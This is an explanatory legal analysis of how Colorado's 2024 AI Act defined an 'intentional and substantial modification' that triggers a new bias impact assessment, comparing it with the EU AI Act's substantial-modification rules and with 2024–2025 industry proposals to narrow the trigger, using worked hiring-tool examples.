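# "Intentional and Substantial Modification" in Colorado's AI Act: When a Changed AI System Must Be Assessed Again

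## What the 2024 Act required when an AI system was changed

The Colorado AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, was meant to protect people from discrimination when businesses use AI systems to decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024) described it as the first US state law of its kind. It never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). In May 2026, they repealed it and replaced it with a different law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

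The 2024 Act, which has since lapsed, required a business to check an AI system for bias again after an "intentional and substantial modification" of the system. The reason was that a bias check covers only the system as it was that day, and the companies that sell these systems change them constantly. Most of the difficulty is in working out which changes the phrase covered.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) placed duties on deployers and developers. A deployer was a business that used a high-risk AI system. A developer was a business that built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. A company could be both. A system was high-risk if, when used, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected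 a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or their cost or terms. For example, a system that gave a human recruiter a score to consider was high-risk if the score could alter the outcome.

Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavored people on a protected ground such as race, age, sex or disability. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, interpret this as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than another. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.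 Deployers also had to write an impact assessment analyzing the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards, and to write another when the system was modified.

### The definition of a modification

Section 6-1-1701(10) defined an intentional and substantial modification as a "deliberate change" to an AI system, provided the change "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk" of algorithmic discrimination. No court or regulator ever applied this definition, so several hard cases can be answered only by interpreting the text. In April 2026, Attorney General Philip Weiser told a federal court that he would not make rules until the legislative session ended or enforce the Act until rulemaking was over, StateScoop reported. On April 27, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks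 Injunction* (2026).

The definition first required a "deliberate change", so someone had to intend the change, though not the risk it created. The vendor, the employer or a consultant could make the change, but it had to alter the system itself. If an employer kept the same hiring tool and began to receive a different mix of applicants, the risk of discrimination might rise, but on the wording alone this was not a modification.

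The legislature narrowed the definition before settling on the words "results in". The Colorado General Assembly's first version of *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), introduced by Senator Robert Rodriguez, counted a change to a high-risk system if it "creates, or potentially creates, any new risk". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), drafted for the Senate Judiciary Committee, dropped changes that only potentially created a risk and added "reasonably foreseeable". The definition had reached its final form by the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024). A change still only had to result in a risk, so the duty applied before any actual harm, such as an applicant losing a job.

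Because the definition said "any", it set no minimum size for the change or the risk, despite the word "substantial" in the term. The test was whether the change created a new risk, so a one-line edit to a scoring formula could qualify, while a complete rebuild that created no new risk did not. The committee amendment did set a threshold elsewhere. It defined algorithmic discrimination by whether a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, and it covered a change to a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) if the change "materially changes the purpose", but the test for other AI systems included no such word.

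The word "new" is the most awkward to apply. Suppose a hiring tool already passes over applicants above 50 somewhat more often than younger ones, the employer's assessment records this, and an update then doubles the gap. Read literally, the Act attaches no consequence to the update, because the risk of age discrimination already existed and has only grown. Yet an update that adds a faint risk on some other ground triggers a full assessment. A court could have avoided that result by treating the added harm as a new risk, and the law's protective purpose would have supported it, but the court would have had to read "new" as "new or greater", which the legislature did not write. The Act also set no baseline for deciding whether a risk was new. The comparison could be with the previous version, the last assessment or the system as the deployer first bought it, and an update that brought back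 an old fault could come out differently under each.

The remaining element, a "reasonably foreseeable risk", is an objective standard that depends on what a sensible business would have anticipated, whatever this particular one knew. It is less clear whose foresight counted. The employer owed the assessment, but a vendor that picks new training data can foresee risks that an employer receiving the update may not. The risk also had to be one of *unlawful* treatment or impact, so a statistical gap between groups was not enough by itself. Someone also had to judge whether the gap would violate anti-discrimination law.

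### Assessing the risk to learn whether to assess it

This made the trigger circular. To find out whether it owed an assessment, a deployer had to know whether the change created a reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. But the central item in the assessment was an analysis of whether the system posed any such risk. A careful employer would therefore do the hardest part of the assessment before knowing whether the law required one.

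Employers also had a reason not to look closely at a change, because if they found a new risk, they had to write a full assessment that the attorney general could demand to see. The objective standard offered some protection against this, since a business could not plead ignorance of a risk that any competent business would have spotted. But the attorney general would have had to work out, perhaps a year or two later, what had been foreseeable on the day of the change, and no provision expressly required the deployer to record why it had decided that a change was not a modification.

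This circularity would have mattered less in practice. A short screening of each update (what changed, whether scores moved, and for whom) takes much less work than a full assessment. Deployers could have done this screening within the risk management program that section 6-1-1703(2) required, which had to include processes to identify, document and mitigate discrimination risks over the life of the system. A cautious deployer could also have assessed every release without first deciding whether the Act required it. A deployer that wrongly decided a change required no assessment would still have had to examine the system again within the year, because the Act also required an annual assessment.

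### Systems that keep learning

Some AI systems go on adjusting in use. A hiring tool might shift the weight on a qualification according to which candidates recruiters accept. The bill as introduced had no exception for high-risk systems of this kind; it excused learned changes only in generative systems, which produce content such as text or images. The committee amendment added the exception that became law. A change was not a modification if:

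- the system continued to learn after the developer supplied it or the deployer put it to use;
- the change resulted from that learning;
- the deployer, or a third party under contract to the deployer, had predetermined the change when completing the initial impact assessment; and
- the system's technical documentation included the change.

The "and" means that a change had to meet all four conditions. The hardest to meet is that the deployer predetermined the change. Nobody can list in advance exactly what a system will learn, so if "predetermined" meant the precise change, the exception would hardly ever have applied. It makes more sense to read the word as covering a kind of change whose limits were described in advance, for example that the tool would reweight work experience and certificates each month but never take in new categories of data. The text does not settle the point. It refers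 to the *initial* assessment, however. Read literally, this means that a deployer that switched on learning two years after buying the tool, and described it in that year's assessment, would have been too late.

This burden oddly fell on the deployer, even though the vendor usually designs how a product learns. The vendor's own planning counted only if the vendor was also the contractor that carried out the deployer's initial assessment. Two employers could therefore buy the same self-adjusting tool and see it change in the same way, yet be treated differently under the Act because only one had described the learning in its initial assessment.

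The exception did not cover ordinary software releases. When a vendor retrains a model in its own offices and ships the result to customers as a new version, the tool the customers were already using has not learned anything. Such a release had to be judged under the general definition, like any other deliberate change, even if the vendor had planned and documented it years ahead.

### What a modification set in motion

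The deployer, or a contractor acting for it, had to complete an impact assessment within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available. The Act also required an assessment for the system's first deployment and another at least once a year. The statute joined the annual and post-modification requirements with "and", although the Department of Law paraphrased them as a duty to update the assessment "annually or after substantial modification".

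The most natural reading is that the 90-day period for completing an assessment ran from the release of a qualifying update, not from its installation. If a vendor released an update on September 1, the assessment was due by November 30, and an employer that installed the update on October 1 would have had 60 days left. A further qualifying update on October 15 would have had its own deadline of January 13, though nothing in the text prevented a deployer from covering both updates in one document finished by the end of November.

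These provisions also did not stop the deployer from using the changed system during the 90 days allowed for reassessment. From September 1 to November 30, the new version could score applicants before its assessment was finished. The general duty of reasonable care applied throughout, and a deployer that used an obviously biased version could not have used the 90 days as an excuse.

Every impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits. It had to analyze the known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and give the steps taken against them. It also had to cover the categories of input data, the outputs, any data the deployer used to customize the system, the metrics for performance and known limitations, the measures for telling consumers about the system, and the monitoring and safeguards after deployment. The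 deployer had to include only information it reasonably knew or had available. Rice and colleagues pointed out that the Act prescribed no particular test or audit, which spared deployers from ill-chosen metrics but, in the view of civil society groups, left them considerable room to declare their own systems fair.

After a modification, the deployer had to add a statement to its assessment on how far its use of the system had matched, or varied from, the uses the developer intended. This would have revealed that an employer had been using a tool for a purpose its developer never intended. It is strange that this was the only addition, because the assessment did not have to compare the old version with the new, and how they differ is what one would most want to know about a change.

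The deployer had to keep its latest assessment, all earlier ones and the related records for at least three years after the system's final deployment. The attorney general could require the deployer to hand over any of these within 90 days of a request, and they were exempt from Colorado's open records law. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment completed for another law also counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one the Act required.

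Developers also had to keep a public statement of the types of high-risk systems they had built or modified and how they managed the discrimination risks, and to update it within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. This was of limited use to deployers, because a vendor that made and released a change on September 1 could update its statement as late as November 30, the day its customers' assessments were due. Developers separately had to give deployers, as far as feasible, the documentation needed for an impact assessment. The natural reading is that this duty applied again to each new version, but the Act set no deadline for providing the documentation for a changed system.

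A modification could also change who counted as a developer. The Act's definition of "developer" included anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system, so a deployer that changed a purchased tool in a way that created a new foreseeable risk might take on a developer's duties in addition to its own, as Rice and colleagues also noted. In its 2024 paper, the Department of Law asked the public whether the two definitions were sufficient, what the role of "downstream developers" should be, and in what circumstances companies customize third-party systems or refine them with their own data. It never issued rules that answered these questions.

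Small deployers were exempt from the reassessment duty if they met certain conditions for as long as they used the system. They had to employ fewer than fifty full-time equivalent staff, not train the system on their own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The system also had to continue learning from data from other sources. Read literally, that last condition excluded systems that did not learn at all, which is unlikely to have been the intention. The exemption removed the requirements for a risk management program, impact assessments and a public statement. The duty of care and the notices to consumers remained, as Rice explained in *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*. A firm of thirty people that bought a hiring tool and met these conditions therefore owed no assessments, but it lost the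 exemption if it trained the tool on its own past hires.

Only the attorney general could have enforced these requirements. A missed reassessment would have been an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation according to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a challenge to the Act by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The deployer would also have lost the presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the Act gave to deployers that complied with their section.

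### Four changes to a hiring tool

For example, an employer with 400 staff might buy a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview those with the highest scores. Because the tool is a substantial factor in employment decisions, it is a high-risk system under the Act. The vendor is its developer, and the employer is its deployer.

**The vendor retrains the tool on new data** and releases the result on September 1. The change is deliberate and the learning exception doesn't apply, so the employer's duty to reassess depends on whether the retraining creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Suppose the new data come from firms where few people have ever taken a career break, and the retrained tool marks down gaps in employment. A competent vendor would foresee that this may disadvantage women and people with disabilities more than others. If the old version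 had no such tendency, the risk is new, and the employer must complete an assessment by November 30. If the old version already marked down gaps and the new one does so more heavily, it is unclear whether the employer must complete an assessment, because a worse risk may not count as a new one. If the retraining creates no new foreseeable risk, the employer doesn't need to complete another assessment until the next annual one, though it will need some information from the vendor to be sure of that.

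Suppose a hiring tool kept learning after deployment and, over six months, adjusted to recruiters' choices until it favored graduates of a few colleges. If the employer's initial assessment and the technical documentation both covered this kind of adjustment, the Act's exception for learned changes applied. If not, it is unclear whether the drift was a modification, because the Act required a "deliberate" change and nobody chose this one. One could argue that the employer deliberately used a tool built to change. There is also a strong argument that the legislature would not have needed an exception for learned changes if they never counted as modifications. But even if the drift counted, it had no release date, so it is hard to say when the 90-day period for a new assessment began. The annual assessment and the separate yearly review for discrimination suited this case much better.

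**The employer adapts a scheduling tool to rank applicants.** Its engineers alter a second product it owns, which books interview rooms, so that it ranks candidates by merit. This turns a tool for a narrow procedural task into a high-risk system. Any foreseeable risk of discrimination in the ranking is new, because the tool did not rank anyone before. The employer also becomes a developer as well as a deployer, but a developer that was also the deployer did not have to produce the developer's documentation unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated business. The deadline for the assessment is less clear. Because the product was not high-risk before the change, the assessment is arguably the initial one for a newly deployed system, for which the Act gave no 90-day allowance.

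**The vendor fixes a display bug** that cut off long names on the recruiters' screens. The change is deliberate, but it doesn't alter the scores or their order and creates no new foreseeable risk, so the employer doesn't owe a new assessment. Section 6-1-1705(2) also protected the ability to "identify and repair technical errors", but it did not plainly excuse the consequences of a repair. If the bug had hidden some applicants' scores altogether, and fixing it changed who got an interview, the vendor could still have made the repair at once, but the employer would have had to ask whether it created a new risk.

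## How the EU AI Act's "substantial modification" differs

According to the law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Colorado's legislature modeled the 2024 Act on the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but took a narrower view of the risks. Colorado's rules on changed systems were also narrower, because a change mattered only if it created a new risk of discrimination. The EU test covers changes that affect a system's compliance with any of the law's requirements for high-risk systems, as well as changes to the system's purpose.

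### Compliance or purpose

Most duties under the EU law fall on the provider, the business that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027.

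Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment because, according to Recital 128 in the law's explanatory preamble, the changed system "should be considered to be a new AI system".

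The recital covers a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the article covers only a change that does affect it. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the narrower wording should prevail.

The concept comes from product-safety law, as Daniel Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, a modification is judged by whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Including increased risk matters for an update that only worsens an existing bias, which Colorado's 2024 Act arguably did not cover. Under the EU test, the update only has to affect compliance, which Schnurr says may happen when retraining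 alters a system's accuracy for different groups.

Read literally, "affect" also covers improvements. If a vendor retrains its tool to remove a bias and creates no new risk, its customers would have owed no reassessment under the 2024 Act. In the EU, the vendor might need a new conformity assessment if it had not planned the retraining. CERRE warns against a reading so broad that companies delay improvements. Companies that constantly update AI products would benefit from a narrower reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that includes its paper.

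Colorado nearly copied part of the EU test. A 2024 Senate Judiciary amendment, L.001, included a separate rule for general-purpose models that is not in the enacted text. Under that rule, a deliberate change to such a model was an intentional and substantial modification if it affected compliance, materially changed the model's purpose, or created a new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The amendment did not specify which requirements "compliance" referred to, whereas the EU definition refers to a particular chapter of the law.

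The EU has a separate test for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model. The guidelines' rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test applies only to models, so it does not determine whether a hiring tool built on one needs a new conformity assessment.

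### Changes the provider planned

Under the EU AI Act, a change of any kind is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the initial conformity assessment. Colorado's 2024 Act made this exception only for changes that a system learned in use. For example, a vendor that retrains its hiring tool every quarter can keep releasing new versions in the EU without a new conformity assessment, provided that the initial assessment covered the retraining and its limits and the new versions stay within them.

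This gives providers considerable control over their future duties. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment each company will face later. A provider has to assess the changes it plans for, and CERRE reads the exemption for learned changes as ending at the limits set in the risk assessment, which should make it harder for providers to write plans loose enough to cover anything.

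That exemption, in Article 43(4), applies only if the provider predetermined the learned changes at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Colorado's exception is so similar that its drafters probably adapted the EU one, replacing the provider with the deployer. This would explain why Colorado employers, who had to do the assessment as deployers, also had to predetermine the changes. In the EU, the company that designs how a tool learns also carries out the assessment, so it is well placed to set limits on what the tool can learn.

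The EU definition does not require a deliberate change either. If a hiring tool drifts toward favoring graduates of a few colleges and the vendor never planned it, the drift is still a change, and the remaining question is whether it affects the tool's compliance or purpose. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, it was unclear whether such drift counted.

### Who reassesses, and when

The EU AI Act treats a substantially modified system as new, so the provider has to reassess it before supplying it or putting it into service. In Colorado, the deployer would have had to reassess the system within 90 days after the change became available, and could have used the changed system in the meantime.

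Under product-safety law, a manufacturer shows that a product is safe before selling it. If someone then alters the product beyond what the manufacturer assessed, it needs a new assessment before it is sold, because the old one no longer describes it. Colorado's legislature was concerned with effects on consumers. Whether a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants depends partly on who applies, for which jobs, and where the employer sets the cut-off score. The employer knows these things better than the vendor does, and can learn some of them only by using the tool. That is a reason to make the employer responsible and require it to repeat the assessment every year.

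Both arrangements have gaps, because an EU vendor may never see how its tool treats a particular employer's applicants, and a Colorado employer may never have seen the training data.

The EU conformity procedure is also less demanding for hiring tools than its name may suggest, because vendors assess their own products. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. After a modification, a manufacturer can keep existing tests and documentation for anything the change did not affect, under the Blue Guide.

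The requirement to assess first complicates testing. Vendors often test an update by moving only some users to the new version. CERRE points out that this could count either as development or as deployment of the modified system, and deployment might require a new conformity assessment if the system is high-risk. The law's general exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows supervised real-world testing of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent.

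Updates that are each too minor to count as a substantial modification can also add up. The EU law requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but it doesn't require a yearly conformity assessment that would catch this. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check, though it notes the extra burden. Colorado's annual assessment would have served much the same purpose.

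Neither law deals well with systems that rely on another system's output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it has already assessed, the alarm system may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The 2024 Act had a similar gap because it applied its test to changes in the system itself.

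### When the employer makes the change

An employer can become the provider under Article 25 by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would have to carry out the new conformity assessment.

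CERRE is less sure about smaller steps. The retailer might use the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, or use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. Changing those settings can affect who gets an interview even though the code stays the same.

Colorado's 2024 Act also turned some deployers into developers, but the EU law goes further and releases the original provider from its role for that system. The original provider must still help, and under the EU's 2026 amendments this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the law does not appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about a modification, so the provider may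 not know that its role has ended.

Purpose is hardest to determine for general-purpose assistants, which have no initial conformity assessment to compare against. A company that uses such an assistant to build a recruiting tool that filters résumés and returns a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it unclear whether the same is true if HR staff only ask the assistant to summarize résumés or compare candidates, and rank the candidates themselves. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, the test would have been whether the assistant was a substantial factor in the hiring decision, which depends on how people use it.

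### The four hiring-tool changes under EU law

| Change | Result under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the tool on new data | The vendor needs a new conformity assessment if it had not planned the retraining and the change affects compliance, even if it only worsens an existing bias. |
| The tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices | There is no substantial modification if the vendor predetermined and documented the changes. Otherwise, drift that affects compliance counts. |
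| The employer adapts a scheduling tool to rank applicants | The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete a conformity assessment before using it. |
| The vendor fixes a display bug | No new conformity assessment is due. |

### Dates, older systems and guidance

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the definition of a substantial modification or Article 43(4).

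Changes also determine whether the EU Act applies to older systems. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. According to the 2026 amendments, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully supplied one unit in time can keep selling others with the same design. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. Colorado's 2024 Act had no comparable exemption, so an employer still using an old tool once the law applied would have needed an impact assessment for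 it.

The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its list *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on a separate question, which systems count as high-risk, with comments open until July 23. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, modeled on existing EU guidance for medical-device software, which combines worked examples with a flowchart.

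## The dispute over narrowing the trigger, 2024 to 2025

The 2024 Act left more than twenty months between its signing and its original start date, and businesses used the time to ask for changes. Their main forum was the legislature's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a panel of lawmakers, business people, academics and advocates that met from August 2024 to January 2025. The definition of an intentional and substantial modification was a side issue there. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), slides for the Colorado Technology Association and its partners, listed it under "Other Proposals", while the "Key Proposals" dealt with matters such as which systems counted as high-risk and the consumer's right to appeal. But industry groups' proposed wording would have changed when and how often an employer had to reassess its hiring tool.

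### The case for a broad trigger

If an employer assesses its hiring tool in January and the vendor retrains it in March so that it marks down applicants with career gaps, the January assessment won't show the change. Rejected applicants can't find out either, and the tool turns away more of them every month. A broad trigger requires someone to review the new version within 90 days, and a standard based on foreseeable risks prevents a vendor or employer from avoiding that duty by not testing the tool. Screening each update first would keep the cost of assessments down.

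The labor, consumer and civil-rights groups that addressed the task force defended impact assessments in general, but not this definition. In December 2024, thirteen of them, including the Consumer Federation of America (2024), urged policymakers to keep the assessments and extend them. They wanted companies to test whether a system was valid, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to, and whether it might violate consumer-protection, labor or civil-rights laws. The slides from their public interest coalition, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, also proposed letting consumers read the results of the latest assessment. Neither document mentioned modifications.

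The coalition's argument about another definition, "substantial factor", also applies to modifications. That term decided whether a system was high-risk, and industry wanted to narrow it. The coalition replied that outsiders usually cannot tell that a company uses such a system unless the company discloses it, so nobody can challenge the company's private conclusion that the law does not apply. It cited New York City's ordinance on AI hiring tools, which a study by academic and public-interest researchers found companies had almost totally ignored. An employer's conclusion that an update was not a modification would be just as private. The parallel is imperfect, because an employer that wrongly skipped a reassessment under the 2024 Act would still have had to tell applicants about the tool and assess it every year.

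### The industry groups' draft

The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed narrowing the definition of a modification in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, a draft dated December 20, 2024. The definition would change from a change that results in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk" of algorithmic discrimination to one that "materially increases the known risk". The groups said "reasonably foreseeable" was vague and "known" was more definite, but they gave no separate reason for "materially increases".

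There is a good case for the change. A company can check which risks it knows about, but the attorney general would have judged in hindsight which risks were foreseeable. Almost any retraining of a hiring model might change how it treats some group of applicants, so a cautious lawyer would count every retraining as a modification, and the employer would pay to assess many harmless updates. A known-risk test would also have removed the circularity in the 2024 Act.

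The draft also added that assessments "are not required more than once annually". In their note, the groups called it unnecessarily burdensome to assess a system more than once a year, or to regularly assess one that had not materially changed. The cap dealt with the first complaint. The second suggests that the groups also wanted to delete the annual assessment, but it is unclear whether the draft did so. If it did, employers would have had to reassess a tool only after a change that met the definition. If the annual assessment stayed, they would have had to assess each tool exactly once a year, and a modification could at most have changed the date.

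Other parts of the industry draft would have increased the effect of these two changes. Vendors would have had to document for their customers only the risks they already knew about. A deployer that complied with its duties would have been conclusively treated as having used reasonable care, whereas the 2024 Act created only a presumption. An employer that had completed its one assessment and met its other duties would therefore have been protected from liability under the Act even if a later release was obviously biased.

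The groups also wanted employers to keep records for three years after completing an assessment, rather than three years after last using the system. They argued that vendors upgrade systems so continuously that nobody can say when the last deployment occurs. The complaint is fair, but their version would have let an employer discard an old assessment while still using the tool, losing the record of how the tool behaved before the changes.

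### BSA's redline

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, was more comfortable with reassessment. In September 2024, BSA (2024) told the task force that it appreciated the impact assessment requirement but worried that the Act might cover many companies that do not develop high-risk systems. It asked for a clearer definition of a modification and, on December 18, proposed one in a marked-up copy of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*.

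BSA's version of the definition had two parts. A system that was not already high-risk counted as modified if someone intentionally changed or established its purpose so that it became high-risk, a test that resembles the EU's purpose test. A system that was already high-risk counted as modified if someone intentionally changed its "core capabilities" in a way that "materially increases reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination when the system is used in a consequential decision.

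The first test is clearer than the 2024 Act because no one has to estimate a risk to apply it. An employer that turns a scheduling tool into one that ranks applicants, for example, has changed the tool's purpose. The second test is harder to apply because BSA did not define "core capabilities". Retraining a hiring tool could fall outside the definition, since the tool still scores applicants and only the scores have changed. The definition would then exclude one of the most likely sources of new bias. But retraining could also be covered, if judging applicants is the core capability and the retraining has altered it.

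BSA kept the annual assessment, the reassessment within 90 days of a modification, and the exception for systems that continue to learn. It removed the 90-day deadline for developers to update their public statements after a modification, but left a general duty to keep the statements accurate.

BSA also wanted a company that became a developer by modifying a high-risk system to be responsible only for "actions related to the risk the entity introduces" and for information it held or controlled. This limit is reasonable for a consultant that adds one feature to a tool and has never seen the original training data. It works less well when bias results from both companies' work, as when a vendor's model slightly underrates applicants with career gaps and a consultant's new filter rejects everyone below a certain score.

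The same limit applied to deployers, which is hard to reconcile with the 90-day duty that BSA kept. When a vendor retrains its tool, the employer has to reassess a risk that the vendor introduced. The employer could have argued that this was not its responsibility, although it arguably introduces the risk to its own applicants by choosing to use the new version.

Another change in the BSA redline might have prevented more reassessments than its new definition of a modification. BSA limited high-risk systems to those designed or modified "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision, while the enacted Act also included systems that were a substantial factor in making one. Under BSA's wording, a tool that gives recruiters a score to consider might not have been high-risk.

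### Known or foreseeable, new or greater

The main objection to the industry groups' test is that it discourages testing. Suppose two vendors retrain their hiring tools on the same flawed data. One tests the new version, finds that it disadvantages women and tells its customers, who must then reassess. The other doesn't test, so its customers know of no increased risk and don't have to reassess. The 2024 Act's foreseeability standard offered some protection against this, but the industry draft would have excused any customer who didn't know of the increased risk.

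The draft also did not specify whose knowledge counted or when. If a vendor released a biased update on September 1 and discovered the bias on December 15, the 90 days would already have ended on November 30. The employer might have been in breach without knowing it, or might not have had to do another assessment until the next annual one, if there was one.

The industry groups' best reply would have been that the annual assessment would catch such cases. Their draft still required assessments to analyze "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks, so an employer that completed one every year would have had to look for problems nobody had yet found. The annual assessment makes the known-risk test much easier to defend. Without it, an employer could have avoided reassessing for as long as it and its vendor avoided learning of any problems.

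Both proposals were broader than the 2024 Act in one respect, because they counted increases in existing risks, such as an update that doubles a known age gap. But both required the increase to be material, and neither set a baseline for measuring it. Unless each release was compared with the last assessed version, a vendor could have widened the gap by one percentage point a month without any single release causing a material increase.

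None of these drafts used a definition that covered any new or materially greater foreseeable risk, which would have fixed the problem with "new" without rewarding ignorance of risks.

The table applies the three definitions, assuming that the hiring tool is high-risk under each.

| Change | 2024 Act | Industry groups' draft | BSA redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update doubles an age gap the employer already knew about | Unclear, because the risk is not new | A modification if the increase is known | A modification if the update changes core capabilities |
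| Retraining adds a serious, foreseeable bias that nobody tests for | A modification | Not a modification | A modification if the retraining changes core capabilities |
| An update adds a faint but foreseeable risk on another protected ground | A modification | Probably not, because the increase is not material | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The employer adapts a scheduling tool to rank applicants | A modification if the ranking creates a foreseeable risk | A modification only if the added risk is known and material | A modification if the tool's new purpose is to make consequential decisions |

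### How many assessments a year?

The burden of the 2024 Act depended heavily on how often vendors changed their products. Suppose a vendor releases a new version of its hiring tool every month, and each release creates a new foreseeable risk. If each release needed its own assessment, an employer using the tool would have to write twelve a year, and the industry groups' complaint would be easy to understand.

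A more lenient reading of the Act lets one assessment cover several modifications. The Act's rule that a single assessment could cover comparable systems supports this reading. An assessment completed on March 31 could then cover the releases of January 1, February 1 and March 1. The next three assessments would be due by June 30, September 29 and December 30. The employer would need four assessments a year, which would also satisfy the annual requirement.

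Four assessments is roughly the minimum for an employer in this position. The employer would need more if each assessment took two months to write and left out any releases that arrived during that time. But few vendors would create a new discrimination risk every month, and releases that created none would not count.

The industry draft's cap would have reduced the four assessments to one. An employer that completed its assessment on March 31 would not have had to write another for a year, even if the April 1 release introduced a serious bias. The cap would have left some changes unassessed for nine months longer. A compromise could have allowed a short supplement on what had changed, with a full assessment once a year. Neither the 2024 Act nor either industry proposal provided for this.

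### What happened to the definition

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force did not choose between the proposals. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), released on February 3 (Privacy Daily, *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues*, 2025), grouped the disputed provisions by how likely the two sides were to agree. It listed the "timing of and triggering events for impact assessments" among the issues on which agreement seemed achievable with more time. It put the definition of a modification in a harder group, where agreement depended on other parts of the law. The report suggested that changes to the definition "may be rendered irrelevant" if the sides agreed on fixed intervals for assessments.

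Fixed assessment intervals made sense for deployers, because an employer that had to assess its tool on a set date would not need to decide whether an update was a modification. But the definition also determined who became a developer and when a developer had to update its public statement, and fixed intervals would not have settled either question.

In spring 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act and chaired the task force, introduced *Senate Bill 25-318* with Representative Brianna Titone. The bill adopted fixed intervals for assessments and would have deleted both the definition of an intentional and substantial modification and the 90-day reassessment. A deployer would have had to complete an assessment before first using a high-risk system or by January 1, 2027, whichever was later, and then once a year while using it.

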